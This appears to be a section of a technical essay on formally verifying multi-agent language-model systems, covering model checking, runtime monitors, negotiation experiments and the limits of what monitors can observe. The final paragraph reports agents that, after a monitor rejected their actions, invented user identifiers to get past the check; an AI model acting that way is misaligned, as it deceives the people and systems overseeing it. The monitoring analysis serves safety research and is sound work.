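An agent that learns from a conversation doesn't change its policy in the formal sense, because a policy already specifies how the agent acts after every possible history. Updating the agent's weights does change its policy, unless the formal model describes when updates happen and what they do. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could change how a negotiating agent bargains by replacing the AI model behind it, without any sign of the change in the format of the messages.

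In the example, suppose the deployer has studied version 1 of the reviewer, which objects to exactly the bad builds. The developer then releases version 2, which never objects. If the deployer doesn't notice, it will treat every silence as proof that the build is good. A model can include this risk by making the version part of the position and letting the environment change it. Unless the deployer can see the version, K_deployer *good* is then false after a silence, even if the deployer knows what each version does.

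The company can avoid the problem by keeping the reviewer on one version and showing the version number to every agent that relies on it. Otherwise, each update requires a new check of the system, and agents that have studied only the old version should no longer count as knowing the reviewer's policy.

### Is the undecidable case the realistic one?

A survey by Dantas and colleagues found 38 studies from 2022 to 2026, only two of which verify multi-agent systems. One combines several factory robots into a single automaton and checks the task plans that a language model writes for them, to make sure that the robots act in the right order and don't collide. The other, AgentVerify, places the language model inside a single finite-state machine and allows it to produce any output. Neither uses ATL or a game-theoretic notion such as equilibrium. Two is not a complete count of the literature,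 since the survey's follow-up check found ten relevant studies of various kinds that the original search had missed.

The survey criticises both studies for reducing several agents to one sequential system. This criticism is only partly fair. If the robots' plans are already fixed, combining them into one automaton is the standard way to check what will happen, and it keeps everything that matters for collisions. But the combined automaton can't show what a group of agents could achieve with other policies, or what each agent knows.

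The survey also points out that model checking ATL is undecidable when agents have perfect recall and can't see everything, and calls this "the realistic case for LLM agents" because they don't see each other's internal reasoning. That reason supports only the assumption of limited observation. Language-model agents don't have perfect recall, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and any files it keeps are finite. With a fixed limit on memory, each agent has finitely many policies, so the problem is decidable.

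Limited memory doesn't make the problem easy, however. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so an algorithm that tries every policy would never finish in practice. The survey is right that we can't expect a general solution for such agents, but the reason is the size of the problem.

The undecidability result is about whether suitable policies exist, which operators of a system often don't need to know. For example, a company that has already built its reviewer and deployer wants to know whether these two agents will ship a bad build. That question is decidable if the company has a finite model of both agents.

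The company does need to ask whether a strategy exists when it designs new agents or worries about an attacker. Work by Belardinelli and colleagues on information-sharing systems implies that this problem is still decidable for a single attacker with perfect recall. If an attacker controls two agents that see different things, we can replace them in the model with one agent that sees everything either of them sees and chooses both their actions. If this stronger attacker can't force a harmful outcome, the real one can't either, but if it can, the check is inconclusive.

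### Checks while the agents run

A company that cannot model the whole system can still check individual actions as they happen, which is called *runtime verification*. Albayaydh and Zhao place a program between negotiating agents to inspect each message before delivering it. The agents communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced for agents from different organisations. They see each other's messages but not each other's prompts or reasoning. If a message breaks a rule, for example by skipping a turn or revealing a secret bid too early, the program returns it to its sender.

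In the main experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One valued A twice as much as B, and the other had the opposite preference. If each takes all of its preferred good, their total value is 400. An even split gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials per condition with each model:

| Model | Condition | Trials with an agreement | Average share of the maximum, when they agreed | Standard deviation |
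|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% (about 97% after correction) | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

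The results for free conversation are corrected for two agreements that the software failed to recognise. The checks made results more consistent for Llama 3.1 8B, but the difference for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance. The checks had little effect on the average, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to an even split throughout, which is unsurprising because an even split breaks none of the rules. In a separate task, three agents had to divide five jobs between them and succeeded in only one of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to their own implementation, so it is weak evidence about runtime checks.

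A monitor's observations limit which properties it can check. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that a monitor can give exact answers about a property if and only if any two histories that look the same to it also have the same answer. This is the requirement of uniformity applied to monitors. In the auction, an agent that values the item at 75 and one that values it at 90 can both bid 75, so a monitor that sees only messages can't check whether bids are truthful. For the same reason, a monitor that sees the reviewer's silence but not the build can't tell whether the reviewer should have objected.

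Filtering what a monitor receives can also change the meaning of a rule. In one of Ferrando's examples, an agent that repairs a computer system needs a recent approval before each repair. If "recent" means "within the last six events" and someone filters out routine diagnostic events to save time, an old approval will look recent.

Ferrando's software can also stop an action before it takes effect. This guarantees that no forbidden effect occurs if four conditions hold:

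- Every effect passes through a point where the monitor can hold it.
- Checks and effects happen one at a time, so that nothing changes between a check and its effect.
- The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, always stops the action.

These conditions can hold for tools that the company controls. They fail for anything a vendor's agent does on the vendor's servers, even if the agent reports its progress. They also fail for checks on recorded actions, such as those studied in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026), because the actions have already taken effect.

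If the conditions hold, we can delete the forbidden transitions from the game structure. Suppose a monitor sees the test results and blocks any build that fails from shipping. Then no policy of the reviewer or the deployer can ship a bad build, where "bad" means failing those tests. A deployer that sees its shipment go through also knows the build is good, even under the uninformed semantics and without knowing anything about the reviewer.

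However, blocking bad actions doesn't make agents finish their work. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor checked the actions of two small open-weight models on simulated customer-service tasks. The monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a rejection, they often invented user identifiers to get past the check, and the monitor blocked those attempts too. Nobody has replicated these figures, and stronger models may do better. Still, the experiment shows why a model used to verify F *right* must include what agents do after a rejection, since that determines whether a good build ever ships.
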